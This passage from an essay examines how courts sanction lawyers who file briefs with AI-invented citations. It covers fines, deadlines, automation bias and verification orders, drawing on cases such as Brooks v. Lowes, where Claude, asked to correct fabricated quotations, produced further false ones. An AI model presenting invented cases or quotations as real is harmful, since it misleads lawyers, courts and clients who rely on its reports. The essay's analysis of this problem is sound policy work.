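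Experiments have tested actual fines, but not with AI. Daniele Nosenzo, Theo Offerman and colleagues (2014) had people play a game in which one player could skip a required effort and the other could pay to inspect. Fines reduced skipping. The game has the same structure as careless delegation, except that the players knew the size of the fine and what skipping would save them.

A small fine can also backfire. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that late arrivals by parents roughly doubled after six Israeli day-care centres began fining them about $3, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service. Lawyers are less likely to react this way because their fines come with a public finding of misconduct. Still, the result supports Judge Clarke's worry that $500 per fake might look like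 a fair price for skipping research.

### Asking the AI to correct itself

Lawyers' explanations of their mistakes suggest why a penalty may fail to deter carelessness, though people facing a sanction have a motive to give the most forgivable account. In May 2026 Judge Jerry Edwards of the federal court in western Louisiana decided *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) reproduces in part. A lawyer named Wilkins had used Claude to write a brief, and a law clerk found invented quotations in the draft. Wilkins asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them, according to AFP.

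Edwards fined Wilkins $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. He praised the lawyer's candour but found it "difficult to fathom" how someone who knew the risk could trust the same system to repair the brief. Wilkins had paid for verification, and the clerk did it properly. But he seems to have treated the brief as already checked, even though the new text also needed checking.

A larger fine does little to prevent this kind of mistake. Suppose that comparing the seven quotations with the real opinions takes half an hour and costs $150, and that a false quotation has a one-in-four chance of leading to a penalty. If Wilkins thought the corrected brief had a 20% chance of containing an error, a $3,000 fine would make the check worthwhile. If he put the chance at 1%, the fine would have to be $60,000. It is far easier to change that belief by making clear that any text an AI system has rewritten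 counts as unchecked.

Steven Schwartz made a similar error when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and so did Steven Feldman when he ran a brief through three rounds of AI review. Heavy penalties might lead more lawyers to rely on AI for checking, because a frightened, rushed lawyer can add another AI review with almost no effort. Some of these reviews would catch real errors, but the lawyer could easily come away more confident than the review justified. Wilkins has since promised that "a human with a law degree" will check every citation and quotation before he files, which is a more useful rule than resolving to be careful.

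### Deadlines

Lack of time is a common explanation. In May 2026 Jason Greaves, who represented a former Homeland Security official, told a federal judge in California that he had used Claude to draft a motion because of "tight time constraints". The motion contained "phantom" quotations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). Judge Scott Schlegel, who serves on an American Bar Association task force on AI, told AFP that time pressure is no excuse and that lawyers should do their job and read the cases.

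A larger fine can affect lawyers who are short of time, but mostly before the last day. A lawyer who expects to pay heavily for a false citation has a reason to start earlier, take on fewer cases or ask for an extension. On the final evening, a fine of a few thousand dollars matters less than missing the deadline, which may lose the client's case. The lawyer could still leave out any cases there is no time to read, since a brief citing six cases that someone has read is usually safer than one citing twenty unread cases.

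Courts can also reduce the pressure. A judge could accept a brief on the deadline and allow two more days to withdraw citations or correct quotations, but not to add arguments. The opponent would then need two more days to reply. Lawyers who planned badly would benefit most, but the rule would burden other people much less than searching for cases that do not exist. Automated lookup tools also reduce the pressure.

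### Trust that grows with use

Users of a reliable system get little practice in finding errors. If 1.23% of citations are false, someone who checks 50 of them has a 54% chance of finding every one genuine. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues showed in 2004 that people who learn odds from experience tend to give rare events less weight than people who read the odds. A lawyer with a long run of good results may therefore underestimate the risk even after reading about *Mata*.

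People also learn from experience to expect that they will not be caught. Suppose an unchecked brief has a 22% chance of containing a false citation, and one false citation in four leads to a penalty. A lawyer who never checks has a 57% chance of filing ten such briefs without a penalty. Each unpunished brief makes checking seem less necessary. Raising the fine has no effect on lawyers who treat the chance of an error as zero. Courts could influence these lawyers by auditing briefs at random and telling lawyers when their briefs had been checked. Firms could do so by planting false citations in their own drafts.

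Correcting people's estimates of how often an AI is wrong may not be enough. The students in Skitka's study thought that the aid was wrong almost one time in five, but they still followed it, even though the correct gauges were on the same screen. They had other tasks to do at the same time, as does a lawyer with several cases. A required step in the filing process does not depend on how much anyone trusts the AI.

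### Not knowing the danger

Some lawyers say they did not know AI could invent cases. Law360's *Louisiana Atty Takes Responsibility For AI Usage Snafu* (2026) reports that John Walker, a Louisiana lawyer, took responsibility for a faulty brief in February 2026. He said he was new to the tools and had not appreciated the risk that ChatGPT would hallucinate. One of the lawyers in the Mississippi case told Judge Aycock that she did not know what a "hallucinated" case was. Rock Fusco & Connelly note that a bankruptcy court had also caught her that year.

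These claims are hard to test, and each is more convenient for the lawyer than admitting laziness. If they are true, these lawyers needed a warning rather than the threat of a larger fine.

Edwards wrote that ignorance "is no longer an excuse". Ten weeks before *Brooks*, in *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), he had ordered another lawyer to explain unverified citations. Ignorance remains a better explanation for people without lawyers, who are less likely to read legal news.

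### Orders that require a check

Some judges have begun to prescribe procedures. In May 2026 Judge Stacey Neumann of the federal court in Maine ordered a lawyer who had filed unchecked citations to take a course on generative AI and create "clear procedures" at her firm, but did not fine her, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). Vaquill reports that in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the federal appeals court in San Francisco required certificates from the sanctioned firm for two years, in addition to the fines and suspensions.

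Such orders can help people who believe they have already checked, because a judge can state what counts as checking. Wilkins thought his citations had been checked, so an order to verify them would not have stopped him, but an order requiring a person to open every cited case after the last change to the text would have. Some evidence also supports courses. In a related experiment, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, though not the number of unannounced events they missed. Adding a second crew member reduced neither.

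A lawyer can write down a required procedure and then ignore it, just as they can ignore any other duty to check. In a case described by the law firm Ropes & Gray, a Louisiana lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed the citations in his final draft, even though a law clerk and another lawyer had been involved. Judges who order procedures could ask the lawyer to submit copies of the cited pages with the next few briefs, and fine the lawyer for any that are missing. A small fine would then be enough, because the court would almost certainly notice missing pages.
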